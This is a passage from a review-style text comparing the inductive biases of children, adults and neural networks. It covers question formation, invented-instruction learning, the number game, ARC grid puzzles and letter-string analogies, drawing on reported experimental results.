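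*How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) summarises the main evidence about children's preference, which comes from Crain and Nakayama (1987). Children aged 3 to 5 followed the main-auxiliary rule much more consistently than the first-auxiliary rule. Their many mistakes usually fitted a structural rule. A typical mistake has the form "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?", which starts with the main auxiliary but also leaves it in its old place. Ambridge and colleagues (2008) found occasional mistakes that fitted the first-auxiliary rule, so the preference is strong but not absolute.

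### Networks with the same ambiguous examples

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to either repeat a statement or turn it into a question. The networks learned to repeat statements like "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", but never saw one turned into a question. The relative clause was therefore familiar, and only the choice between the rules was new.

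The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and updated an internal state after each word. McCoy and colleagues compared three kinds of recurrent unit (SRN, GRU and LSTM) and three versions of attention, which lets a network refer back to the input as it produces output. They trained 100 copies of each combination. Most networks rarely wrote the whole question correctly, so the table gives the median share of test questions that began with the main auxiliary.

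| Unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRN | Failed the basic task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Only two of the nine combinations favoured the main auxiliary. Attention by content made the SRN more likely to choose it than attention by position did, but had the opposite effect on the GRU. SRNs with attention by content chose the main auxiliary between 17% and 90% of the time, although they differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. This is a much wider spread than Ritter and colleagues found in the shape bias of their image networks.

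The difference between GRUs and LSTMs seems to arise partly because a GRU keeps the values in its internal state between −1 and 1, while an LSTM has a second state with no such limit. When McCoy and colleagues added a limit to the LSTM with attention by position, its main-auxiliary share rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU reduced its share from 78% to 54%. Counting words may be easier without the limit, and counting helps a network find the first auxiliary.

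A second task showed that even the GRU's 78% did not reflect a general preference for structure. The networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The correct verb is "swims", which agrees with the subject, "zebra", but a rule based on word order would choose "swim" to agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". The training examples fitted both rules. All the recurrent networks that learned the basic task overwhelmingly made the verb agree with the nearest noun, with median scores of 4% or less for the correct verb.

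The only design that preferred structure on both tasks combined words into phrases, and phrases into sentences, by following a tree diagram of each sentence's grammar. The researchers supplied these trees, whereas children have to work them out for themselves. The design chose the main auxiliary 99% of the time and the correct verb 94% of the time. It could also learn the word-order rules when the examples required them, so its choices on ambiguous examples reflected a preference rather than an inability to learn the alternative. However, when McCoy and colleagues replaced the correct trees with a uniform pattern that ignored grammar, the scores fell to 5% and 7%.

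### Networks that learned from speech to children

McCoy and colleagues used artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 75 words. Real speech might contain better clues to structure, so Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers to predict each next word in about 8.5 million words that adults had said to children. They then compared the probabilities that the networks gave to six possible questions for each statement. The table shows how often each type of question received the highest probability, with "The dog who has seen a boy did try" as the example statement.

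| Question | LSTMs | Transformers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy try? (main-auxiliary rule) | 12% | 6% |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? | 14% | 21% |
| Did the dog who seen a boy did try? | 14% | 16% |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | 39% | 31% |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? | 20% | 25% |
| Has the dog who seen a boy did try? (first-auxiliary rule) | 1% | 1% |

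In total, 40% of the LSTMs' choices and 43% of the transformers' began with the main auxiliary (the first three rows). But the networks chose the fully correct question less often than random guessing among the six would have. They almost never chose the question that the first-auxiliary rule produces, so they weren't following that rule either. If Yedetore and colleagues had offered only the two questions that follow a complete rule, they would have missed this.

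In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs taken from speech to children. They almost always chose the right first word for ordinary questions they hadn't seen. When the two rules predicted different first words, the networks' choice fitted the first-auxiliary rule more often than the main-auxiliary rule. It also depended on which auxiliaries the statement contained. For some pairs, the networks usually began the question with the same auxiliary, regardless of its position in the statement. Preferring particular words in this way is a third way to extend the examples, although it isn't a rule of English.

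The amount of text was roughly realistic, since American children hear about 10 to 33 million words by the age of three. But children also hear intonation and can see what people are talking about, which may help them work out the structure. Yedetore and colleagues conclude that to learn as children do, a learner given only text needs stronger biases than these networks have. They think the missing bias is probably toward structure, but their results don't rule out that some other general-purpose learner would succeed.

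### What moves networks towards the main auxiliary

Later researchers have found several conditions that make networks more likely to prefer the structural rule. DuSell and Cotterell (2025) list four from earlier work in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*: supplying the correct trees, pretraining on a huge amount of text, training on the meanings of sentences, and continuing to train long after performance on ordinary examples stops improving.

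Results from pretrained models are the most relevant to current language models but the hardest to interpret. If the *Wall Street Journal* contains questions that distinguish between the two rules, a large collection of web text almost certainly does too. The task is no longer underspecified for a model trained on such questions, so its ability to form questions correctly is weak evidence about its inductive bias.

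The training objective (what the network has to predict) also matters. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared five objectives in transformers without pretraining, and found a bias towards structure in those trained on language modelling. A language model has to predict every word of the statement as well as the question. Predicting all of these words could favour structure because the same kinds of phrase recur in different parts of a sentence, and a grammar built from phrases describes that repetition more compactly than one based on word order.

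*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), a reply to critics of using language models as evidence about language, cites this result to show that a more realistic objective leads to the structural rule on the same data that had led earlier networks to the wrong rule. DuSell and Cotterell count the same work among the cases that needed unusually long training. Yedetore's networks also learned by predicting the next word but did not acquire the structural rule, so the objective alone can't be sufficient.

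DuSell and Cotterell instead changed the network's design by giving transformers a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first retrieved. A stack is useful for grammar because a reader who meets "who has talked" has to finish that clause before returning to the main one. The network learned to use the stack from sentences alone, without any syntax trees.

Their ordinary transformer gave more probability to the main auxiliary than to the first one as the opening word, but it gave the complete question formed by the first-auxiliary rule more probability than the correct question. Scoring only the first word would therefore have made this network look human-like. The best transformer with a stack gave the complete correct question an average probability of 32%, compared with a typical accuracy of 0% in earlier work. This is an improvement, but other outputs still received 68%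 of the probability. On a version of the tense task, even the transformers with stacks tended to match the verb to the nearest noun.

In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network that learns the structural rule in one language will apply it in another. They trained small transformers on German, Russian, Japanese or English text, and then on English text stripped of sentences that could distinguish the two rules. The test used sentence pairs like "Dogs on the donkey play" and "Dogs on the donkey plays", on which guessing would score 50%.

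| First language | Score without separating sentences in it | Score with them | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.5 |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 1.7 |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.0 |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.5 |

The networks carried over very little from the first stage to the second. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every English word a new code in the second stage, so that the stages shared no vocabulary, even the gain from English to English shrank to 0.8 points. Sharing just 1,000 codes (for words or parts of words) restored the gain. The researchers had frozen most of each network during the second stage, which may have limited what it could learn. A second test, made from natural sentences, showed a clear gain only when the first language was English.

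McCoy and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained a GRU on both of their tasks, only one of which was ambiguous. Training on unambiguous questions raised the network's accuracy at choosing the verb in the tense task to 99%, but only when the sentences in both tasks used the same auxiliaries. Even then, the network had probably copied an agreement pattern that happened to appear in the question data. In both experiments, the apparent preference for structure seems to have been tied to particular words.

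Recent findings therefore conflict less than they appear to. DuSell and Cotterell say that research since 2020 has mostly found no human-like preference in common network designs, apart from the special conditions above. Futrell and Mahowald argue that today's language models do represent grammatical structure, but concede that these models don't always generalize as people do. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, connect the two positions by arguing that pretraining can give a network entirely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch. They also note that people learn language from an estimated 10 to 100 million words, compared with trillions for large models, and that models trained on human amounts of text are much less impressive. The fluency of large models is thus weak evidence that they would make the same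 choices as children given the same data.

### Three preferences in learning invented instructions

Grammar is awkward for comparing the preferences of people and neural networks, because adults already know the rules and large models have been trained on text that follows them. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, avoided this problem by inventing a language in which each instruction stands for a row of coloured circles. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "lug" a blue one. Other words modify the words next to them. "Dax fep" means three red circles, and "kiki" reverses the order, so "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle, then a red one.

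In the first experiment, participants saw two examples of each such word and then produced the circles for new instructions. They got 84.3% right, and 76.0% when an instruction combined several of these words. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples got at most 2.5% right. But the networks had no other experience, while the participants had spoken a language for most of their lives.

This experiment had correct answers, but people's mistakes suggested that they came with preferences of their own. Lake and colleagues identified three:

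| Preference | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A new word names a new thing (mutual exclusivity) | If "dax" means red, "zup" probably means some other colour. |
| One word maps to one meaning (one-to-one) | "Lug fep" becomes two circles, one for each word, when the correct answer is three blue circles. |
| Output order follows word order (iconic concatenation) | "Dax kiki lug" becomes red, then blue, when the correct answer is blue, then red. |

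The one-to-one preference could account for 24.4% of all mistakes. Among mistakes on instructions with the reversing word, 23.3% kept the original order.

Lake and colleagues then gave participants deliberately ambiguous instructions and told them that several answers were reasonable. In one problem, "dax" meant red, the only colours available were red and blue, and participants had to guess the meaning of "zup". Eighteen of 22 people answered with a single blue circle, and two more gave another answer that wasn't simply red. In three other problems, people had to combine words without having seen any combinations, and 93.9% of responses kept the order of the words.

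People followed mutual exclusivity less often when the examples contradicted it, or when six colours were available instead of two. Lake and colleagues suggest that, with five unnamed colours to choose from, participants may have thought the experimenter didn't expect them to rely on mutual exclusivity. In three further problems, every available colour already had a name, so people had to give up either mutual exclusivity or the one-to-one preference. Their responses split evenly, so a network that always made the same choice would match at most half of them.

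In the last experiment, participants saw no examples and had to invent the circles for seven instructions, such as "fep", "fep fep" and "fep wif". Of 29 people, 17 gave answers that fitted all three preferences, using a different colour for each word and putting the colours in the same order as the words. Twenty-three gave each word a consistent meaning and kept the order, though some used several circles for one word.

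These preferences help learners as well as mislead them. A learner who memorized each instruction without breaking it into parts could never interpret a new one. Most words in the first experiment fit all three preferences, and people made mistakes mainly on the ones that didn't.

### Networks that practise the preferences

Lake and colleagues say that standard networks of this type lack all three preferences, and Gandhi and Lake reported in 2020 that neural networks lack mutual exclusivity in particular. Ordinary training probably works against it. If the training examples contain only red, green and yellow answers, every correction makes blue less likely, whatever the input. The network is then unlikely to answer blue when it is given a new word, although a person would choose blue.

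*Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (2019) reports that meta-learning can teach a network the preference. This method trains a network on a long series of small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each task matched four invented words with four colours at random. The network saw the meanings of three words and had to use the fourth correctly. Memorising meanings didn't help because they changed from task to task, but the network could always succeed by assuming that the unnamed colour belonged to the unexplained word. It learned to apply this assumption in new tasks.

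Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on many small instruction tasks and compared its answers with people's, including on an open-ended test with no correct answer. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, say that networks trained by meta-learning capture the variety in people's answers better than purely symbolic models, which apply explicit rules. People take shortcuts that such rules don't allow, so a model that always followed the rules would be less like people, although more accurate.

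However, the researchers choose the practice tasks, so they may be building in the human patterns they later find. In the 2019 tasks, the network could get the fourth word right only by using mutual exclusivity. If the fourth word had always shared the first word's colour, the network would presumably have learned that pattern just as readily. Its success shows that a network can learn to prefer mutual exclusivity, but not that it would do so without such practice.

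The objection is weaker if the aim is to explain where people's preferences come from. Children also practise, and most new words they hear probably name things they have no word for yet. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ordinary text can also be a form of meta-learning, because predicting varied text requires a model to pick up new patterns from context. If so, a language model could acquire human-like preferences without anyone designing tasks to teach them.

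A more demanding test would be whether a network shows human patterns that its practice tasks did not reward. People relax mutual exclusivity when many colours are unnamed, and they split evenly when mutual exclusivity conflicts with the one-to-one preference. Practising only on tasks with one unnamed colour would not reward either pattern. If the network showed them anyway, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared inductive bias than success on the kind of problem it had practised.

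## Inducing rules from numbers and coloured grids

In the number game, a task the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, a computer program follows a hidden rule to produce whole numbers between 1 and 100. If it produces 16, 8, 2 and 64, people usually conclude that the rule is "powers of two", so they expect 4 or 32 next, but not 10. The rule "even numbers" also fits all four examples.

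In the dax problem, the colour and shape rules predicted the examples equally well, so the examples couldn't favour either. The number game is different because the program chose the numbers. If it were drawing at random from all the even numbers, it would be a strange coincidence for the first four to be powers of two. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, set out the mathematics. Suppose a rule h covers |h| numbers and the program draws each example at random from them. The probability of n examples that all fit the rule is then

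P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

and it is zero if any example doesn't fit. This is the size principle: when two rules fit the same examples, the rule that covers fewer numbers makes those examples more probable, and its advantage grows with each new one. There are 6 powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100, so each example multiplies the odds for powers of two by 50/6.

| Numbers seen | Likelihood ratio (powers of two : even numbers) |
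| --- | --- |
| 16 | 8.3 |
| 16, 8 | 69 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | about 4,800 |

Someone who initially thought "even numbers" 100 times as likely would still end up favouring powers of two by about 48 to 1. (Padmanabhan and colleagues also count 1 as a power of two, which lowers the last ratio to about 2,600.)

The size principle alone would favour overly specific rules. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" covers only the four numbers seen, and makes them about five times as probable as "powers of two" does. People don't propose that rule, presumably because they give it a low prior probability.

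Two learners with the same prior could still choose different rules if they made different assumptions about how the examples were chosen. If someone else had picked the four numbers and the program had only confirmed that each one fitted, both rules would predict four confirmations, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.

The size principle seems to apply beyond numbers. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested it on diverse existing data and found broad support.

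### Language models in the number game

In 2016, Bigelow and Piantadosi published the judgments of 606 people on 255 sets of one to four numbers. Two groups of researchers have since given the same sets to language models.

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models, of which GPT-4o was the strongest. They used the 146 sets of numbers that fit at least two of 33 rules. For example, 93, 43, 83 and 53 are all odd and all end in 3. The researchers measured how closely yes-or-no answers from people and models matched the narrowest rule that fit. People matched it more closely as they saw more examples. Given the same question as people, the models mostly did no better than random answers. Llama 3 answered yes to 85% of the questions, while people answered yes to 24%. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples.

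GPT-4o behaved much more like people when the prompt listed the relevant properties of every number, such as "64 is even, a perfect square". Two worked examples of reasoning had a similar effect. GPT-4o could already identify nearly all of these properties, so the prompt probably helped by getting the model to use them. But the list also gave the model the same properties that the researchers used to score it, and people had no such list. The result shows that GPT-4o can prefer the smaller rule, but not that it does so without being given candidate properties.

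*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found the opposite error in o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Given a single number, such as 15, the model accepted few others. People also accepted numbers close to 15 and, to some extent, other multiples of 5. The difference shrank with more examples.

To find out why, Bazigaran and Sohn compared both learners with several versions of a Bayesian model. The model's hypotheses included mathematical rules and ranges such as "20 to 30". The scores below measure how far each version's answers were from the learner's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

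| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, with equal weight on rules and ranges | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| With the best-fitting weight on rules | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version ignores the prior, and it matched o1-mini best. It also explains the model's response to the single example 15, because the smallest set that contains 15 contains only 15. People were closer to the versions that average over many hypotheses.

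The version without the size principle (third row) fitted people's responses almost as well as the best version and slightly better than the standard one. The principle may matter less across these 255 sets than it does for the four powers of two, perhaps because it has little effect when people see only one or two numbers.

Bazigaran and Sohn also conclude that o1-mini relies more heavily on rules than people do, but the difference is small. The best-fitting weight on rules was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the effect of the property lists suggests that the models' answers depend heavily on the prompt, so it is risky to assume that current models make either error.

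### Coloured grids and core knowledge

The number game has a fairly short list of plausible rules, but the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, allows almost any rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer is correct only if every cell is right.

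Countless rules fit a few pairs of grids, so a puzzle has a single correct answer only if solvers share some preferences. Chollet assumes that they share "core knowledge", the basic concepts of objects, number, geometry and space that people acquire very early in life. He describes ARC's assumptions as "designed to be as close as possible to innate human priors". He also assumes that solvers will prefer simple combinations of these concepts to complex ones. In effect, ARC is a large collection of underspecified tasks in which the intended rule is the one that Chollet expected people to find natural.

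People often find that rule, but far from always. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the 800 public puzzles to 1,729 people, and about ten people attempted each one. On the harder half, people solved 47.8% at the first attempt and 64.2% within three. All but 10 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person.

AI systems scored well below people at the time. LeGris and colleagues looked at two systems, and the better one, which had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs, scored 38.5% on the same harder half with one attempt. Later in 2024, Chollet and colleagues tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on a different set of 100 puzzles, where it scored 76% or 88% depending on how much computation it used. Beger and colleagues report that reasoning models have since exceeded human performance on the original ARC. In their own runs on the harder public half, GPT-5.2 scored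 77% and 81% with one attempt per puzzle.

Scores on ARC puzzles don't show which rule a solver used. Most of the puzzles test the rule on just one new grid, and two different rules can give the same output for that grid. In one puzzle from a related benchmark, the answer had to be a light blue line either along the top or down the right-hand side. A solver who didn't know what determined the line's position could guess between the two and be right about half the time.

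### The rules behind correct grids

Beger and colleagues asked models to state their rule as well as draw the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles designed to be fairly easy for people. Each puzzle tests one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The models received each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour. From this text, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 60.2%. People, who saw images, got 73.0% right.

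The researchers then sorted the rules into intended ones, unintended ones that still fitted all the demonstrations, and wrong ones that didn't. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and the three models gave one rule of each kind:

| Kind of rule | Model | Rule, in short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the highest and lowest coloured regions |
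| Unintended | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two |
| Wrong | o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size |

Gemini's rule treated colours as numbers with an order, although the designers had assigned digits to the colours arbitrarily. The rule fitted every demonstration but produced the wrong output for the test grid.

Sorting rules takes some judgment. Four members of the team independently labelled the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of the labels on average (chance-corrected agreement κ = 0.70). This agreement is high enough to compare large groups of rules, but any single label could be disputed.

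The next table covers only the puzzles where the solver drew the correct grid. The models' figures come from a run in which they could also write and execute code, which slightly changed their accuracy (o3's was 75.6%).

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Wrong | Not classified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
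| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The 27% for o3 and 7% for people mentioned earlier combine unintended and wrong rules. Gemini's combined share was also about 27%, and Claude's was 19%.

Looking only at correct grids also misses many of the unintended rules. When o3 drew the wrong grid, 52% of its rules still fitted all the demonstrations in an unintended way. Across correct and wrong grids, 76 of about 137 unintended rules (55%) led to the correct grid, compared with about 264 of 275 intended rules (96%). Some of this gap may arise because o3 used unintended rules more often on harder puzzles. But one would also expect a gap if the two kinds of rule agree on the demonstrations and often differ on a new grid.

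Many of the unintended rules used a feature that happened to correlate with the intended concept. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. This worked in the demonstrations because the shapes on top covered part of the bottom one, but the rule could wrongly select a thin shape on top. Other rules described the output in terms of neighbouring cells, without referring to objects.

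The wording of the rules suggests the same thing. People more often used words such as "shape" and "square", while models more often used "cell", "row" and "value". Beger and colleagues call this comparison preliminary because they chose the words after reading the rules.

### How well the difference holds up

Nobody collected people's rules for the 27% of grids they got wrong, so the comparison with people covers only correct grids. Even for those, the researchers could not classify 18.8% of people's rules. If all of those were unintended or wrong, people's share would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since only about 9% of the rules the researchers could classify were unintended or wrong. The comparison with Claude is less secure, because people would match its 19% if about 60% of their unclassified rules were unintended or wrong. That is still a high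 proportion, but people who can't explain a correct answer may be more likely than others to have reached it by a poor rule.

A more serious problem is that people saw the grids as pictures, while the models read them as digits. Someone reading digits might also notice that the lowest numbers kept disappearing. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they were responding to others who had taken high scores on this same digit format as evidence that models reason with humanlike concepts, and that the rules show high scores are not enough to support that conclusion.

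The reply successfully rebuts that conclusion, but it does not show that people and models would prefer different rules if they received the same input. The study is therefore weaker evidence about inductive bias than about what benchmark scores mean.

The models' results on images are only weak evidence about how input format affects the rules they infer. When o3 saw images and could run code, 30% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, about the same share as with digits. But models often used the code to analyse the picture, so o3 may still have been working with numbers. It got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so its grid accuracy in this format understated its ability to infer the rules.

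Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". In two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so a solver who relied only on objects and positions should have done equally well. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made models depend on the digits. Strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

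A single run also doesn't reliably show which kind of rule a model prefers on a given puzzle. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, without code. Two runs of o3 gave the same kind of rule 68% of the time, compared with about 47% expected by chance. The overall share of each kind of rule hardly changed between runs. It is therefore safer to say that o3 uses unintended rules on a substantial minority of puzzles than to say which puzzles those are.

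The rule analysis covers only o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. Beger and colleagues revised the paper in October 2026 without adding newer models. They argue, correctly, that the difference between performance and competence matters for any model, but the 27% figure may not hold for current ones.

### Wrong grids

A wrong grid can show a solver's preferences more clearly than a correct one, because different wrong rules usually produce different grids. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people in two experiments and looked for cases where at least five people had drawn the same wrong grid. In one puzzle, where people had to complete a rotating pattern, 54 drew the correct grid at the first attempt and 71 drew one of three common wrong ones. Many people who drew a common wrong grid did so as directly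 as others drew the correct one, so they were probably applying a definite rule.

These shared errors are good evidence that people have inductive biases in common. But the study didn't test any models, so it can't show whether models tend to produce the same wrong grids.

Earlier comparisons suggested that people and programs make different kinds of errors. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell found that many human errors were careless slips, signs of giving up, or near misses by someone who had clearly grasped the concept. Errors by GPT-4 and specialised puzzle-solving programs were harder to interpret.

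LeGris and colleagues (2024) compared wrong grids from people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT-4o system. All three were about equally far from the correct grid, with an average distance of 0.19 on a scale adjusted for grid size, but the human and machine errors were 0.25 apart from each other. The researchers conclude that people and machines make substantially different errors. Like κ, the 0.25 figure needs to be compared with the same measure between two people, which they don't report. If two people's errors were also typically 0.25 apart, the machines' errors would be no more unusual than another person's.

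Some of the other differences probably reflect how people entered their answers. About 30% of people's wrong grids had the wrong dimensions, compared with 8–10% of the machines', but people had to set the size by hand. Nearly 10% of people's wrong grids were copies of a grid already on the screen, compared with 2–4% of the machines'. People had a copy button, and a tired participant could submit a copy just to move on.

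In a newer study, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found more similarity between people and models. They tried to reconstruct the rule behind each wrong grid. They started with a short program for the correct rule, had a language model suggest changes to a few lines, and kept any altered program that drew exactly the same wrong grid as the person or model. This worked for about half of people's errors and about half of those made by open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download.

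Both people and models tended to simplify the rule, to adopt rules that explained only some of the examples, and to connect the wrong features. Models simplified less when they reasoned with more effort. For people, the altered programs were 19% shorter than the originals on half of the puzzles. The same procedure shortened programs by only 5% when its target was the correct grid, so the method doesn't explain most of the difference. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to try eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and keep the one that matched some nearby cells, but some people just mirrored the pattern.

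The method can find only rules close to the correct one, and it usually found more than one program for each wrong grid. A matching program is therefore only one possible explanation of the person's error.

The reconstructed rules also show that people's errors rarely came from a real ambiguity in the examples. Of the human errors that the method could reproduce, only 1.7% came from rules that fitted every example. Another 20.9% came from rules that fitted some of them, such as picking the rightmost object when the correct choice was the least common one, and the rest came from rules that fitted none.

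In ConceptARC, by contrast, just over 60% of o3's wrong grids came with a rule that fitted every demonstration, and most of those rules were unintended. An important difference could be that people stop before they have a rule that fits, while o3 keeps going until it finds one, even if no person would have thought of it. But the two figures come from different puzzles and methods. Beger and colleagues used the rules o3 stated, whereas LeGris and colleagues inferred people's rules from the grids they produced and would have missed any that were far from the correct one.

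Models oversimplify in one study and produce strange, elaborate rules in the other, perhaps partly because simplicity depends on the concepts a solver starts with. Sorting numbers and taking the second smallest is a short instruction in most programming languages, but a roundabout way to describe the middle square in a row of three. "Remove the top object" is a short rule for someone who sees objects, but a much longer one for a solver that must first work out which digits belong together. A person and a model could therefore both prefer the simplest rule that fits and still choose different rules.

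## Completing analogies with more than one defensible answer

The letter-string analogies that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the early 1980s have no official answers, unlike ARC puzzles, which each have one answer that counts as correct. A typical analogy is "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" The solver gets only this one example, and it fits several short rules. University of Sussex's *At least three good answers* lists ijl, ijd and ijk as common answers, which follow from the first three rules in this table.

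| Rule | ijk | xyz | iijjkk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet | ijl | No answer, unless a follows z (xya) | iijjkl |
| Replace the last letter with d | ijd | xyd | iijjkd |
| Replace c with d | ijk | xyz | iijjkk |
| Replace the last group of identical letters with the next letter | ijl | No answer, unless a follows z (xya) | iijjll |

People clearly favour the next letter in simple cases. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) report in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that when abcd changes to abce, most people change ijkl to ijkm. "Replace the last letter with e" is about as short a rule as "replace the last letter with its successor", so a preference for simplicity doesn't explain the choice. People seem to treat alphabetical order as the point of the example.

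That preference doesn't determine the answer for xyz. Indiana University Bloomington includes xyz in a list of these puzzles and notes that the alphabet doesn't wrap around, which rules out xya. A solver then has to use another rule, such as replacing the last letter with d, which gives xyd. A more elaborate answer, wyz, comes from treating z as the mirror image of a, so the first letter moves back by one instead of the last letter moving forward.

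With iijjkk, the solver also has to decide whether the "last thing" is a letter or a pair. Mitchell's *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* includes the string mrrjjj among its sample problems. Its groups contain one, two and three letters, so the solver could extend the last group to four js instead of changing it to three ks.

Background knowledge can also affect the answer. *A complexity based approach for solving Hofstadter's analogies* (2017) gives the example of QWE, which has a simple answer for anyone who knows the English keyboard. The letter after E is R on the keyboard but F in the alphabet.

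### GPT-3 against students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested 57 students and GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) on letter-string analogies. The example in each problem showed one of six changes, such as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters. In the simplest problems, the solver applied the same change to another ordinary run of letters. Harder problems added one to three complications, such as doubled letters or reversed order.

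GPT-3 gave the expected answer more often than the students did, mainly because it did better on the simplest problems. GPT-3 and the students also tended to make more errors on the same kinds of problem (a correlation of 0.70).

In the same study, 40 students and GPT-3 completed digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of digits with one cell blank. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the missing digit is 6. GPT-3 again did better than the average student, although the best student solved every problem.

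Lewis and Mitchell point out that Webb and colleagues used their own intuitions to decide which answers to the letter-string problems showed abstract reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell then counted the same answers as correct in their own experiments. The scores therefore measure how often a solver shared the researchers' preference. On the simplest problems, this is a reasonable substitute for people's preference, because most people answer that way. It is less reliable on the hardest problems. Lewis and Mitchell's participants gave the expected answer to only 26% of problems with three complications, so it may not even have been their most common answer.

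### A different alphabet

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2024) objected that GPT-3's training text might have included letter-string puzzles, a possibility that Webb and colleagues had acknowledged. Hodel and West therefore used counterfactual tasks, a term *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced for tasks that keep the usual procedure but change the conditions. A model with a general method should do about as well on these as on the original tasks, while one that depends on familiar material should do worse.

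Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet so that it began x, y, l, k, w, b, and moved the changed letter two places instead of one, so xylk became xylb. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change, while 121 students remained accurate. GPT-3 did about as well as before only at removing repeated letters and sorting, which can be done using letters already in the string.

Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger test with 28 shuffled alphabets, some with two letters out of place and some with 20. They also made alphabets out of symbols. The table shows how often people and models gave the expected answer, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

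| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with shuffled letters and worse again with symbols. The gap narrowed on harder problems because people did badly too. (GPT-3's score with one complication leaves out the symbol alphabets, which people found hard, so it looks closer to theirs than it should.)

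Lewis and Mitchell's participants also outscored Webb's students on the simplest problems with the ordinary alphabet, so whether GPT-3 scored above human level depended partly on which people took the test.

Lewis and Mitchell changed the digit matrices either by moving the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell or by replacing the digits with symbols.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
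| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
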